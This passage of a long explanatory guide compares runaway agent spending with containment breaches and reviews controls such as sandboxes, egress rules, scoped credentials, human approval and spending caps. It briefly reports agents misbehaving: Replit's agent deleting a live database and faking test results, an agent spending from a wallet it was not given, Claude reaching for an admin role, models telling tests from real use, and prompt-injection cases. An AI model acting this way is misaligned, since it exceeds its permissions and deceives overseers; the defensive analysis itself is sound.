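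Agents are attractive targets because a message that costs nothing to send can set off a long series of paid steps. If a shop's agent spends 20 cents answering each customer email, a thousand pointless emails would cost the shop $200. If one email can make the agent do $50 of research, the same thousand would cost $50,000. The potential loss depends on how much the agent can spend in response to one stranger. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research in which injected text put agents into endless loops more than 80% of the time, so an owner should not rely on the model to detect such an attack.

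A bill does not show whether somebody caused it on purpose. This matters afterwards because restarting the agent may end an accidental loop, but an attacker can resend the message that triggered the spending. Shutting the agent down protects the money, but the attacker has then achieved an ordinary denial of service. Thieves who use stolen AI credentials also run up bills, but they do it to use the model, and the victim's cost is a side effect.

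None of the reports on the accounting agent, Amazon or Maxio mentions an attacker. If only its owner can instruct an agent and it reads nothing from outside, a large bill is more likely to come from a mistake than an attack. An agent that answers the public needs controls for both.

### Planned spending that exceeded the forecast

A bill can also be much larger than expected even when agents do what people want. Lichtenberg mentions reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months. If Uber's engineers needed that work, the mistake was in the forecast, and a control that cut them off in April would have stopped useful work.

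Many companies have since tried to spend less. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* reports, based on leaked messages and internal dashboards, that several companies were limiting their employees' use of AI and asking them to choose less powerful models. These companies have a budgeting problem, and its size doesn't show how often agents run out of control. The widely shared claim that a company spent $500 million on Claude in a single month because nobody had set limits doesn't show this either. The American Bazaar quotes the claim from a social media post that does not name the company.

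People can also waste an agent's resources on purpose. The Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* describes employees who gave agents needless work so that managers would see them using AI. The agents were following instructions, so a better model or a loop detector would not have helped. Amazon had been ranking employees by how much AI they used, but later dropped the leaderboard. Osmonbekov's (2026) *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* reports that by October, Amazon was advising its engineers to embrace AI but also to recognise when it does not help. *Tokenmaxxing* is a mocking name for using as many tokens as possible.

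Total spending cannot distinguish these cases from a runaway agent, but the cost per finished task can help. If a company's bill triples because its agents fix three times as many bugs, the cost per bug stays the same and the forecast was too low. If the number of fixed bugs hasn't changed, something is wasting money. This measure can miss needless work, because a pointless task still counts as finished. Comparing the cost of Amazon's author-matching project with its number of correct matches would have revealed the problem long before the fifth month.

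## Deciding which harms to guard against first

Most organisations cannot put every control in place before an agent starts work, so they have to choose which to put in place first. Risk assessments usually combine how likely a harm is with how much damage it would do. The damage depends on how large the loss can grow, whether anyone can undo it, who bears it and how long it goes unnoticed.

### How the two kinds of harm compare

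Without a limit, an agent's bill keeps growing until somebody stops the agent. The accounting agent's bill grew quickly, while that of Amazon's author-matching project grew more slowly. But anyone who knows the rate of spending can estimate the total.

Nobody can estimate the loss from a containment breach this way, because it depends on what the agent reached and on what other people later do with it. A single password can open a whole company's systems. The worst loss can therefore be much larger than the worst bill, and it is harder to predict.

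The main reason to treat containment harm as more serious than resource harm is that people can replace lost money but cannot take back leaked data. However, a bill that would be minor for Amazon could bankrupt a small firm, and some containment harms are reversible, such as unwanted wiki edits that a volunteer can undo.

An agent's owner usually pays its bills and can limit them in advance, but a leak often hurts people who had no say in whether the agent ran. Resource use can also harm outsiders, such as when an agent overloads a website.

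Overspending is easier to notice than a leak because it eventually shows up on a bill, whereas the owner of copied data still has the original and may never learn of the theft. Even so, Amazon's overspending went undetected for five months.

By these four criteria, containment harm is usually worse, but resource harm may be worse for some agents. For example, an agent that summarises public reports using an expensive paid service could run up a large bill, even though it has almost nothing to leak.

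Frequency, the remaining criterion, is the hardest to judge.

### The OWASP ranking

The Top 10 for LLM Applications (OWASP, 2026) is one attempt to rank the risks of software built on large language models (LLMs) by both expert opinion and recorded incidents. Its publisher, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), is a non-profit foundation. Earlier editions relied on the judgement of security practitioners. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Automatic classifiers identified 6,639 of them (86%) as having enough detail to sort.

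The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incident data for one quarter. ReversingLabs explains that the project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the vote, but a quarter is enough to move an entry when the vote and the data differ widely.

Five of the ten OWASP entries are most relevant to the choice between containment and spending. The security vendors Invicti, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and Mend.io, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, describe how the vote compared with the incidents.

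| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Vote and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, but outside the top ten by incidents alone |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Rose because of the vote |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top by incidents |

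*Excessive agency* means a model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs, so a mistaken or manipulated output can lead to a damaging action. *Unbounded consumption* is uncontrolled use of a model, which can overload a service or run up costs. It can also let an attacker clone the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

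Unbounded consumption rose four places on the OWASP list and excessive agency rose three, although Invicti calls the rise of excessive agency the biggest. OWASP used to treat unbounded consumption mainly as a way to knock out a service, but now puts more emphasis on denial of wallet. Mend.io attributes unbounded consumption's rise to the practitioners' vote, and CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* attributes it to their experience with the cost of running models. The new rank is therefore good evidence that practitioners worry more about bills than they did a year ago, but much weaker evidence that more bills are getting out of control.

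An agent with too many permissions can waste money as well as leak data, so the ranking of excessive agency above unbounded consumption doesn't settle whether containment or resource use should come first. Sensitive information disclosure is a better comparison because it is nearly always a containment harm. It ranked second, four places above unbounded consumption, and the votes were consistent with the incidents. However, ranks do not show how far apart two risks are, and these ranks cover LLM applications in general.

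### Where voters and incidents disagreed

The widest gap was over misinformation, which means false output believable enough for a person or program to act on. In Invicti's example, an assistant reports a critical flaw that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. If the output goes to a tool instead, the same sort of mistake could delete a file or start an expensive job.

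Mend.io suggests that security practitioners think first of attackers and underrate plain errors. The largest publicly known agent bills fit this view, since none involved a known attacker. Mend.io also concludes from the incident record that failures without an attacker are the most expensive, but a count of incidents cannot show what each one cost.

Prompt injection came first in the vote despite its low incident count. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which security teams fight prompt injection so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the low count doesn't confirm it. The count would also be low if attacks were rare, if victims didn't report them, or if the classifiers recorded a leak caused by prompt injection only as a leak. Invicti says low counts mean the defences are working, but that reasoning would apply equally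 to any risk with a low count.

### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP first published a separate list for agents in December 2025. In its LLM list, OWASP treats the model as one component of an application. It directs readers to both lists once a model can call tools, keep a memory between sessions and affect other systems.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) has ten entries: hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, compromised components, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust, and rogue agents. None of their names refers to cost or consumption, so a reader who saw only the names might conclude that agents don't overspend.

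Overspending comes under the second entry, tool misuse. Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues explain in *OWASP ASI02* that tool misuse includes *loop amplification*, in which an agent repeats a tool call without limit. It also includes a bank's agent copying the records of all the wealthiest clients with a database tool it has permission to use. The loop is a resource harm and the copying is a containment harm, but the agent stays within its formal permissions in both cases.

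OWASP's longer catalogue of 17 threats, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, does list "resource overload" separately. OWASP considers agents especially vulnerable to it because they can start tasks and further processes without direct human oversight. But it defines resource overload as a deliberate attack, so the definition would not cover the accounting agent's bill, which resulted from a corrupted record.

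The same catalogue describes a hypothetical attacker who tricks a booking agent into reserving 500 seats instead of one. OWASP classes this as tool misuse, though the harm is a financial loss. The example also shows that overspending can happen in a single order, which a limit on order size would catch but a limit on the number of steps would not.

### Why incident counts cannot settle which harm is more common

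The public collections of incidents have different purposes, and none was built to record ordinary overspending. METR's catalogue records agents that deliberately overreached, OpenAI's page records misalignment, and OWASP drew mainly on databases of software vulnerabilities.

Companies often have a legal duty to disclose a leak of personal data, but a company that wastes $50,000 on a looping agent may have no software flaw to report and no customers to notify. Overspending tends to become public only when employees talk to a journalist, as at Amazon, or when a firm like Mandiant describes a client's case.

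This difference can greatly distort the totals. Suppose leaks and overruns were equally common, but one leak in ten became public and only one overrun in a thousand. A researcher who found every public case would count a hundred leaks for each overrun. Someone who surveyed cost teams instead could easily find more overruns than leaks.

Totals also depend on how people classify the incidents. Replit's coding agent deleted a real database and produced false test results. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use this as an example of a rogue agent, but OWASP's threat catalogue lists it under supply chain attacks. When an attacker planted a destructive instruction in Amazon's coding assistant, one of these two sources classified the incident as tool misuse and the other as a supply chain attack.

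An organisation can use its bills and logs to count overruns and access violations by its own agents. The public record shows only that both kinds of harm have happened to large companies with plenty of technical staff.

### Stolen access to AI models

Some harms are both containment failures and resource harms. In what security researchers call *LLMjacking*, thieves breach a company's containment by stealing its access to AI models, then use up resources that the company is billed for. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports findings from Google's threat researchers and from Mandiant, which dealt with several cases in 2026. The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Some were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and some bills reached as much as $1 million before the thieves lost access.

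In one case, a thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs. The victim lost money more than twice as fast as the company with the accounting agent.

The thief was supplying a service that resells access to AI models. It charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. Google's researchers believe the service can profit only by using stolen keys. There is therefore ready demand for any leaked key, and a thief has good reason to use the key heavily before its owner revokes it.

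According to Markovic, LLMjacking thieves most often get in with a stolen cloud credential. LLMjacking does not require an agent, but agents often hold such credentials, and an agent that leaks one could cost its owner a million dollars while its own token use looks normal. A spending limit would have to apply to the whole account, not just the agent's session, because the thief's calls take place outside that session.

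### The wallet and the problem of control

One of the cases OpenAI disclosed in October involved an agent that paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet it had not been given. The agent crossed a boundary by using the wallet, and it also spent somebody else's money. The payment would not have counted toward a cap on the agent's own budget, because the money came from elsewhere. No bank can reverse a cryptocurrency payment, so money lost this way can be as hard to recover as leaked data.

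The amount matters less here than the fact that the agent obtained money its owner did not control. Researchers who study the loss of human control over AI have treated the two problems together for years. The 2023 study *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* tested whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to unfamiliar obstacles, which it collectively called *autonomous replication and adaptation*. An agent with all three abilities could rent computers and keep running after its developer switched off the original.

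OWASP's threat catalogue makes a similar connection. It describes rogue agents as operating outside normal monitoring, and lists exploiting system resources, taking data and corrupting decisions as things they might do. On this view, an agent that wastes $1,000 of its owner's tokens is a smaller problem than one that secretly obtains $1,000 to spend as it chooses.

### Is overspending a safety problem?

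Overspending is often a matter for the finance department. If a company wastes its own money on a badly planned project, outsiders lose nothing, and someone who understands the budget can best decide whether to continue. For example, calling Amazon's author-matching project a safety failure would not have helped anyone fix it.

Overusing a resource can do harm beyond the bill when other people depend on it. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker sends an AI security system inputs that take so much computing power to analyse that the system detects real threats late. The extra computing might cost very little, but the delay could let an intruder in. In another, an attacker makes an agent use up the quota for an outside service, and legitimate users can no longer use it. The accounting agent also disrupted live transactions while it was running up its bill.

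Speed is another reason to involve people outside finance. A thief who can spend $1 million in a working day will be finished long before a weekly finance review. Whoever receives the warning must be able to revoke a key or stop an agent immediately, and in most companies that means security staff or engineers.

### Containment first

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, argues in OWASP's announcement of the new ranking that businesses should start by containing what a fooled agent can reach. His reason is that expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency.

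Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told ReversingLabs that he would spend less on hardening a model's inputs and more on limiting its access. If a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of a whole database, he says, a breach becomes "a log entry". Both men work for companies that sell this kind of protection. They argue mainly against relying on the model to resist manipulation, and neither compares access limits with spending limits. The better reasons for putting containment first are that nobody can take back leaked data and that the victims are often outsiders.

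Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, argues that restricting agents makes it harder for them to find and repair their own security flaws. He also argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent produces it afresh in every run. He would focus on detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes. This is sensible for failures that people can repair, but it does little for a patient whose records have already leaked, because correcting the cause protects only future patients.

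A more convincing reply is that containment comes first only if the agent can reach something sensitive, which the agent that summarises public reports cannot. Containment also doesn't prevent excessive resource use, because an agent confined to the systems it needs can still use them all night.

### Spending limits first

Few people argue outright that spending limits should come first. Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, comes closest. He told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations. He recommends budgets for each user and session, and limits on steps, tool calls and running time, but he does not say these limits matter more than other controls.

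The argument for setting resource limits first is largely practical. Setting up a prepaid balance without automatic refilling takes a few minutes, while working out which files, accounts and websites an agent needs takes much longer. A cap also limits spending from causes that nobody predicted. It may reduce containment harm a little too, because an agent that runs out of money has less time to access things it should not.

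No practical cap on resource use would stop an agent from leaking a password. Limits can also cause problems. An agent that stops halfway through updating a company's accounts may leave them in a worse state than before, and an attacker who uses up a shared quota can lock out everyone else. Overruns may well be common, but that claim rests on practitioners' experience because nobody has a reliable count.

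### Both together

OWASP recommends addressing containment and resource use together. For unbounded consumption, it advises both request quotas and sandboxes that restrict access to networks and internal services, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Bhavsar and colleagues suggest writing a profile for each tool that states what data the agent may use, how often it may call the tool and which outside addresses it may contact. This saves work because whoever writes the profile has to study each tool only once.

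Mend.io similarly combines least privilege and short-lived credentials with spending limits and human approval for irreversible actions. It notes that security teams have used these methods for twenty years, so most organisations would not have to learn them from scratch.

Advice to do everything gives a small team little help in deciding what to do next. Bhavsar and colleagues end with a checklist of ten measures, and a team could complete the nine easiest while leaving a dangerous permission in place. Mend.io suggests starting with a list of every AI component and asking whether each can call tools, whether it remembers anything between sessions and what it can write to. Those questions would identify an agent that can alter the payroll, but they don't cover how much an agent can spend.

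The three positions conflict mainly over how to use staff time. A simple spending cap takes so little work that it can come first without delaying anything else, even where overspending is the lesser danger. Most of the remaining effort should go into containment if an agent handles other people's data, holds valuable credentials or can change outside systems. Otherwise, the owner can reasonably put more of that effort into controlling spending.

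## Limiting what an agent can reach

An agent's owner can limit its reach by deciding how strongly to isolate it, which files and outside addresses it can access, which credentials it gets, and which actions a person must approve. Human approval works only if the person notices a problem. The other limits still apply when the model makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions.

These limits matter partly because testing a model does not reveal everything it might do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which makes no specific policy recommendations, states that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists sandboxing and ways of identifying agents among the requirements for progress in agent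 safety.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes what a team at the chipmaker learned from attacking agents for six months to find their weaknesses. The agents the team exploited typically had the same problems: too many people could use the agent, its tools could run any code, it could contact any outside address, and it could read passwords and keys. Neither telling the model to avoid risky behaviour nor having a second model judge its actions solved these problems. NVIDIA, which makes one of the sandboxes it recommends, advises owners to enforce limits outside the model.

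### How strongly to isolate the agent

The lightest kind of sandbox uses limits built into the operating system. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The operating system restricts which files and network addresses the agent's commands can access, and applies the same restrictions to any program those commands start. This sandbox needs no separate machine, and the agent can work with the tools a developer has already installed.

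However, this sandbox covers only commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in file tools and its add-on tools still run directly on the user's computer. Codex has a similar gap, so an owner who turns on either sandbox may believe it covers more than it does.

A *container* gives a program its own files and network connection, but shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine. If the whole agent runs in a container, the limits also cover its file tools and add-ons. Somebody has to install everything the agent needs inside the container, and the agent could escape through a flaw in the shared core.

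A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own operating system, so an agent would have to break through another layer to reach the real computer. It uses more memory than operating-system limits do and usually takes longer to start, which matters to a company that runs hundreds of agents. Operating-system limits may be enough for an agent that edits one developer's code and can't reach any secrets, but an agent that runs code from strangers justifies the extra memory and startup time.

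Isolation mainly prevents containment harm. It can also prevent some resource harm, because an owner can limit how much processing power, memory and disk space a container or virtual machine uses. The endless background programs in *Agents of Chaos* could still have run under such limits, but could not have slowed the rest of the computer.

These limits do almost nothing to control spending on paid services. A call to a model or a credit-check company uses very little of the agent's own computer, because the work happens on somebody else's. Any laptop could have handled the accounting agent's four calls a second. Stopping that kind of spending requires a hard cap on the paid account.

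Sandboxes also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes them as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. But they can save work too. When Anthropic introduced its sandbox, Claude Code asked for permission before most commands, and Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced these prompts by 84% among its own staff. Teams whose work depends on many outside systems may save less.

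A sandbox may become less secure after it is set up. NVIDIA advises preventing anything inside it from changing the sandbox's settings. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*. Many showed users that the agent was working in a sandbox, but few showed whether the sandbox was still intact. Feng and colleagues suggest displaying the sandbox's age and any evidence of leaks, but warn that a poor measure could convince users that a broken sandbox is intact.

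### Which files to expose

Read access and write access need separate decisions. An agent with read-only access to a customer list cannot corrupt it but can still leak it. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read and write in the project folder and prevents them from changing files elsewhere. This protects the rest of the computer from accidental deletion, but the agent can still damage the project, so the owner needs a backup or a copy of the folder.

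NVIDIA recommends never letting an agent write anywhere that another program later runs code from, because that program may have much wider access than the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise denying agents write access to logs. Otherwise, an agent that made a mistake could also erase the record investigators would need to find the mistake.

Even if the agent's own commands have no network access, the harness sends whatever the agent reads to the model provider. If a company cannot let a file leave its premises, it has to keep the file out of the agent's reach or run the model itself.

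Restricting file access mostly addresses containment harm, but hiding long logs that the agent does not need also saves money. Hiding too much may waste money instead. If a bug lies in a shared library the agent cannot open, the agent may spend hours trying to fix the wrong file.

### Which outside addresses to allow

An egress rule can block known bad addresses or allow only known good ones. NVIDIA recommends blocking everything by default and allowing only the addresses the task requires. When agents had such rules, the NVIDIA team had to carry out its attacks entirely through the agent, which made them slower and less reliable.

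Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs limits on both files and network connections. A manipulated agent with unrestricted network access could send out any file it can read, and if only the network were restricted, it could use its file access to escape the sandbox and reach the network anyway. Claude Code's sandbox forces traffic through a *proxy*, a separate program that checks each address against a list of allowed addresses and asks the user about new ones. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, where the agent's commands cannot alter it.

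An approved address is not necessarily safe. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Mandiant security test in which sensitive data left a company through an approved destination. Anthropic similarly warns in its documentation that any permitted connection can leak whatever the agent can read.

The rule is stricter if it checks what the agent sends as well as where it sends it. For example, the proxy for the web version of Claude Code checks that the agent sends code only to the part of the project its user chose. Writing such a check for every service takes far more work than listing addresses, so these checks make most sense for the few services that receive sensitive material.

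The Frontier Model Forum describes another approach, based on what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". An agent is most likely to give private data to an attacker if it can access that data, read untrusted material and communicate with the outside world. One proposed safeguard is to prevent any agent from having all three abilities. For example, the owner of an email agent could let it read only messages from trusted senders, restrict which parts of the inbox it can open, or let it write only to approved recipients.

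Each of these restrictions makes an agent less useful for some tasks. A sales agent that ignores unknown senders will miss new customers, and one that can write only to approved recipients cannot answer them. A research agent needs to read unfamiliar websites, so its owner would do better to keep private data away from it. The rule also protects only against data theft. An agent with no outside connection could still follow a hidden instruction to delete files, and one with no private data could still run up a bill.

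Researchers have designed systems that depend less on removing one of the three abilities. The Frontier Model Forum cites CaMeL, which turns a user's request into code in a restricted programming language. The program running this code records where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about its use, so text in a stranger's email cannot silently take over the agent's commands. These rules do not depend on a model recognising an attack, but somebody has to write them.

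Egress rules can reduce resource harm by preventing an agent from calling paid services or overloading websites that are not on its list of allowed addresses. This protects outsiders as well as the owner. OpenAI blocked live internet access during training and evaluation after its own incidents. But a rule that allows an address usually allows any number of requests to it, so one paid service on the list can be enough to empty an account.

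### Which credentials to issue, and for how long

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* points out that many agents use credentials that belong to people or other systems. This makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys. The owner can then cut off one agent without locking out an employee, and can tell the agent's actions from the employee's in the logs.

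The owner also has to decide what each credential allows. The agencies describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. Nobody notices for some time because the logs show a trusted agent doing its job. If the agent could only read contracts and draft orders, the same attack would do much less damage.

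A shared assistant's permissions should also depend on who is asking. The most common problem NVIDIA found was that people could use agents they should not have had access to, including some that held other people's credentials. NVIDIA advises limiting each agent to named users and matching its permissions to those of the person giving the instruction. The agencies give the example of a calendar agent that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Matching permissions this way takes more work than giving the agent a single account, and the agent sometimes has to refuse a reasonable request.

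Credentials that last for months give a thief plenty of time to use them. The agencies recommend replacing these with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and issuing the most powerful ones only when an agent needs them. They also recommend checking permission at every request, because an agent that relies on a check made at start-up may keep access that its owner has since withdrawn.

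A key that expires early limits how much data or money a thief can take, but either loss can still be large. The thief who ran up nearly $1 million in under eight hours was spending about $2,000 a minute. At that rate, a key that expired after fifteen minutes could still cost its owner about $30,000, so the account would need a spending limit too.

Ideally, an agent can use a credential without seeing it. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent works in a sandbox that contains no passwords for the user's code-hosting account. It uses a limited credential to send requests to a proxy, which checks each request before adding the real credential. NVIDIA found that blocking network access did not fully protect credentials the agent could read, because they could still appear in its replies. Keeping the real credential out of the sandbox removes that risk, but the agent can still misuse the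 access the proxy gives it.

Containment and spending limits overlap most clearly in cloud accounts, where an agent that can create machines can also spend money. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee asking Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude instead tried to use a role with full administrative control over the cloud account, and an automated check stopped it. An agent with such a role could typically delete the company's data or rent hundreds of machines, so withholding the role guards against both harms.

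If an agent needs to create machines, least privilege cannot remove the risk of overspending. The owner can restrict the agent to one small type of machine, but the agent could still create too many or leave them running. A quota on the number of machines limits this remaining risk.

Short-lived credentials work best for one-off jobs. The Frontier Model Forum notes that much of an agent's value comes from recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. If the owner has to grant access again each morning, updating the calendar by hand might be easier. Some developers let users grant one-time access to sensitive information or run an agent in a "logged out" mode without any of the user's credentials. A logged-out agent can compare hotel prices but cannot book a room through the user's account.

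### How much to let the agent do alone

OWASP's principle of *least agency* applies to decisions as well as access. TechRepublic describes it as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Suppose two customer service agents can both look up orders and use the payment system. One prepares refunds for an employee to send, while the other decides who deserves a refund and sends the money. They need much the same data, but the second has far more agency.

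Least agency can prevent both kinds of harm. An agent that may only draft messages cannot leak anything by sending them, and one that cannot start other agents cannot multiply its costs through them. But people then have to do the work the agent no longer does. If an employee has to check and send every refund, the agent may save very little time.

A model's good behaviour as a chatbot is a poor reason to give it more autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites research in which models were often more likely to comply with harmful requests as agents than as chatbots.

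The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the strictest official advice, telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent or whether the organisation could simplify or drop the task. In a later notice, the Directorate recommends starting with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and permissions. Many businesses want agents for work that involves customers' data or money, so the earlier advice would rule out some of the most valuable uses.

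Two US agencies helped to write the stricter advice, but NIST's own work on agents is less detailed. Commenters whose responses Riggs and colleagues summarised asked the government for help putting agent security into practice. NIST is planning *overlays*, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system, including single agents and groups of agents. By late October 2026, the project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* had a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI in general. For now, an organisation choosing controls has to adapt NIST's existing catalogue itself or use the agencies' advice.

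### Which actions need a person's approval

The agencies recommend human approval for actions with serious or irreversible effects, such as resetting a system, sending data outside the network or deleting important records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge which actions are dangerous.

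Requiring human approval can prevent both containment harm and large purchases. A reviewer would probably stop an order for 500 seats instead of one. Approval is much less useful against costs that build up in small steps, because each step looks harmless and nobody can review four calls a second. It also causes delays, since an agent that needs permission at midnight may do nothing until morning.

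The main weakness of asking users to approve each action is that they get used to saying yes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to perform an individual action but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they examine plans more closely. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably safe, and some plans may be rejected for reasons unrelated to safety. Users also cannot tell from a plan what an agent will do after it reads a hidden instruction.

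Anthropic measured inattention more directly in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run, whatever the tester chose. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

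The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee with a live database. They also knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not why, which might have made them more careful. Employees could well do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do several times better for approval to be dependable.

Reducing the number of approval requests helps only somewhat. If sandboxing cuts a hundred requests to sixteen, the person may never reach the point where the testers were rejecting only one dangerous command in twenty. But even early in their sessions, the testers rejected only about one in six.

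Too many permission requests also lead people to turn the protection off. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off altogether. An owner who relies on approval therefore needs to know whether employees can disable it.

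People may also approve a harmful action after reading the request carefully. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe operators who approved harmful actions because an agent's confident, polished explanations misled them. Feng and colleagues warn that users may become distracted or complacent in "watch mode", which requires them to supervise an agent while it handles sensitive information. Drivers can similarly keep their hands on the wheel without paying attention to the road. The Frontier Model Forum warns that when people click through approvals without reading them, oversight may be only an illusion.

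Anthropic's answer is "auto mode", in which a separate automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands in the study (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943. Adding a person to a good automated check may therefore help very little if that person sees the same requests.

This evidence comes from the company that sells the product, and other tests show more of the product's limits. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks and helped Anthropic strengthen it. The share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with a 7% chance of success, at least one would succeed about half the time. The synthetic attacks were designed to find weak spots, so the miss rate in ordinary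 use should be lower.

In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts at prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the company's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of such attacks without auto mode, so the result is better evidence that the models resist attacks than that the check stops them.

In NVIDIA's experience, attackers routinely got past models acting as judges. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, because an automated check can catch far more than a tired employee and still fail against a skilled attacker who keeps trying. Such a check can reasonably replace routine approvals, but it is a poor substitute for a sandbox or a narrow credential.

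Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Someone who gets two important requests a week may pay much more attention than a tester on the fiftieth request of the day. The study did not test approvals that were both rare and important, so it cannot show how much better people would be at reviewing them.

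## Limiting what an agent can spend

Nobody can review four calls a second, but a program can refuse the next call once a task has spent its budget. Whether it does so in time depends on what the limit counts, which program enforces it, and how current the spending figures are.

### What a limit can count

A total limit caps how many tokens, dollars or calls an agent can use, while a rate limit caps how much it can use per minute or hour. *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget* (Bertram, 2026) sets both for an agent that sorts customer support requests on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The agent may use 20,000 tokens a minute and 4 million a day, enough for about 208 requests a day. If it got stuck in a loop and ran at the full permitted rate, it would reach the daily quota after 200 minutes. The rate limit would not prevent the waste, but somebody would have more than three hours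 to notice it before the quota stopped it.

A step limit is easy to build because the harness only has to count passes through the loop. But steps differ greatly in price. A hundred steps at the *TraceLab* average of eleven cents cost $11, while a hundred of the accounting agent's calls cost about $333. A step limit will stop an endless loop, but the owner can't work out from the limit alone how large the bill could be.

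The number of agents matters when agents can start others. If at most *N* agents run in total, each takes at most *S* steps and each step costs at most *c*, the bill cannot exceed *N* × *S* × *c*. With 50 steps at eleven cents each, one agent can spend $5.50. If each agent starts three more for four generations, the resulting 121 agents can spend $665.50. Limiting how many agents run at once slows the spending but does not cap it, because new agents can start as old ones finish.

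### From one step to the whole organisation

An owner can set limits at several levels, from a single model call to everything an organisation buys. Some of these limits belong in a *gateway*, a program that relays requests to a model or tool. The amounts in this table are hypothetical.

| Level | Example | Where to enforce it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 4,000 tokens of output per model call | Harness or gateway | A long series of cheap steps |
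| Tool | 20 credit checks per session | Gateway in front of the tool | Spending through other tools |
| Run | $5 per bug fix | Shared record of the run's spending | Too many runs |
| Day | $200 per agent | Gateway | Waste that stays under $200 |
| Account | $2,000 a month | Model or cloud provider | Charges from other providers |
| Organisation | $50,000 a month for all teams | Each provider separately | One bad run that fits within the total |

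Limits at the lower levels act early and stop only the agent at fault. But a $5 cap on each bug fix won't stop a scheduling error from starting a thousand bug fixes overnight, so a daily or monthly cap is still useful as a backstop. That cap has to be loose enough to leave room for everybody's normal work.

Providers cap spending at different levels. *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026) counts five new or revised spending controls from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, between June and August 2026. According to Baker, Anthropic and AWS limit spending per session or run, while OpenAI and Google limit the monthly total. Each control covers only what that company bills, so an organisation that uses three providers needs three caps. This gap is real, although Baker's employer, Torii, sells software for managing app subscriptions and benefits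 from pointing it out.

Baker also reports that OpenAI removed the hard caps from its API earlier in the year and restored them on 22 July. Owners who rely on a provider's cap should check occasionally that it still exists.

### Limits inside the agent's own program

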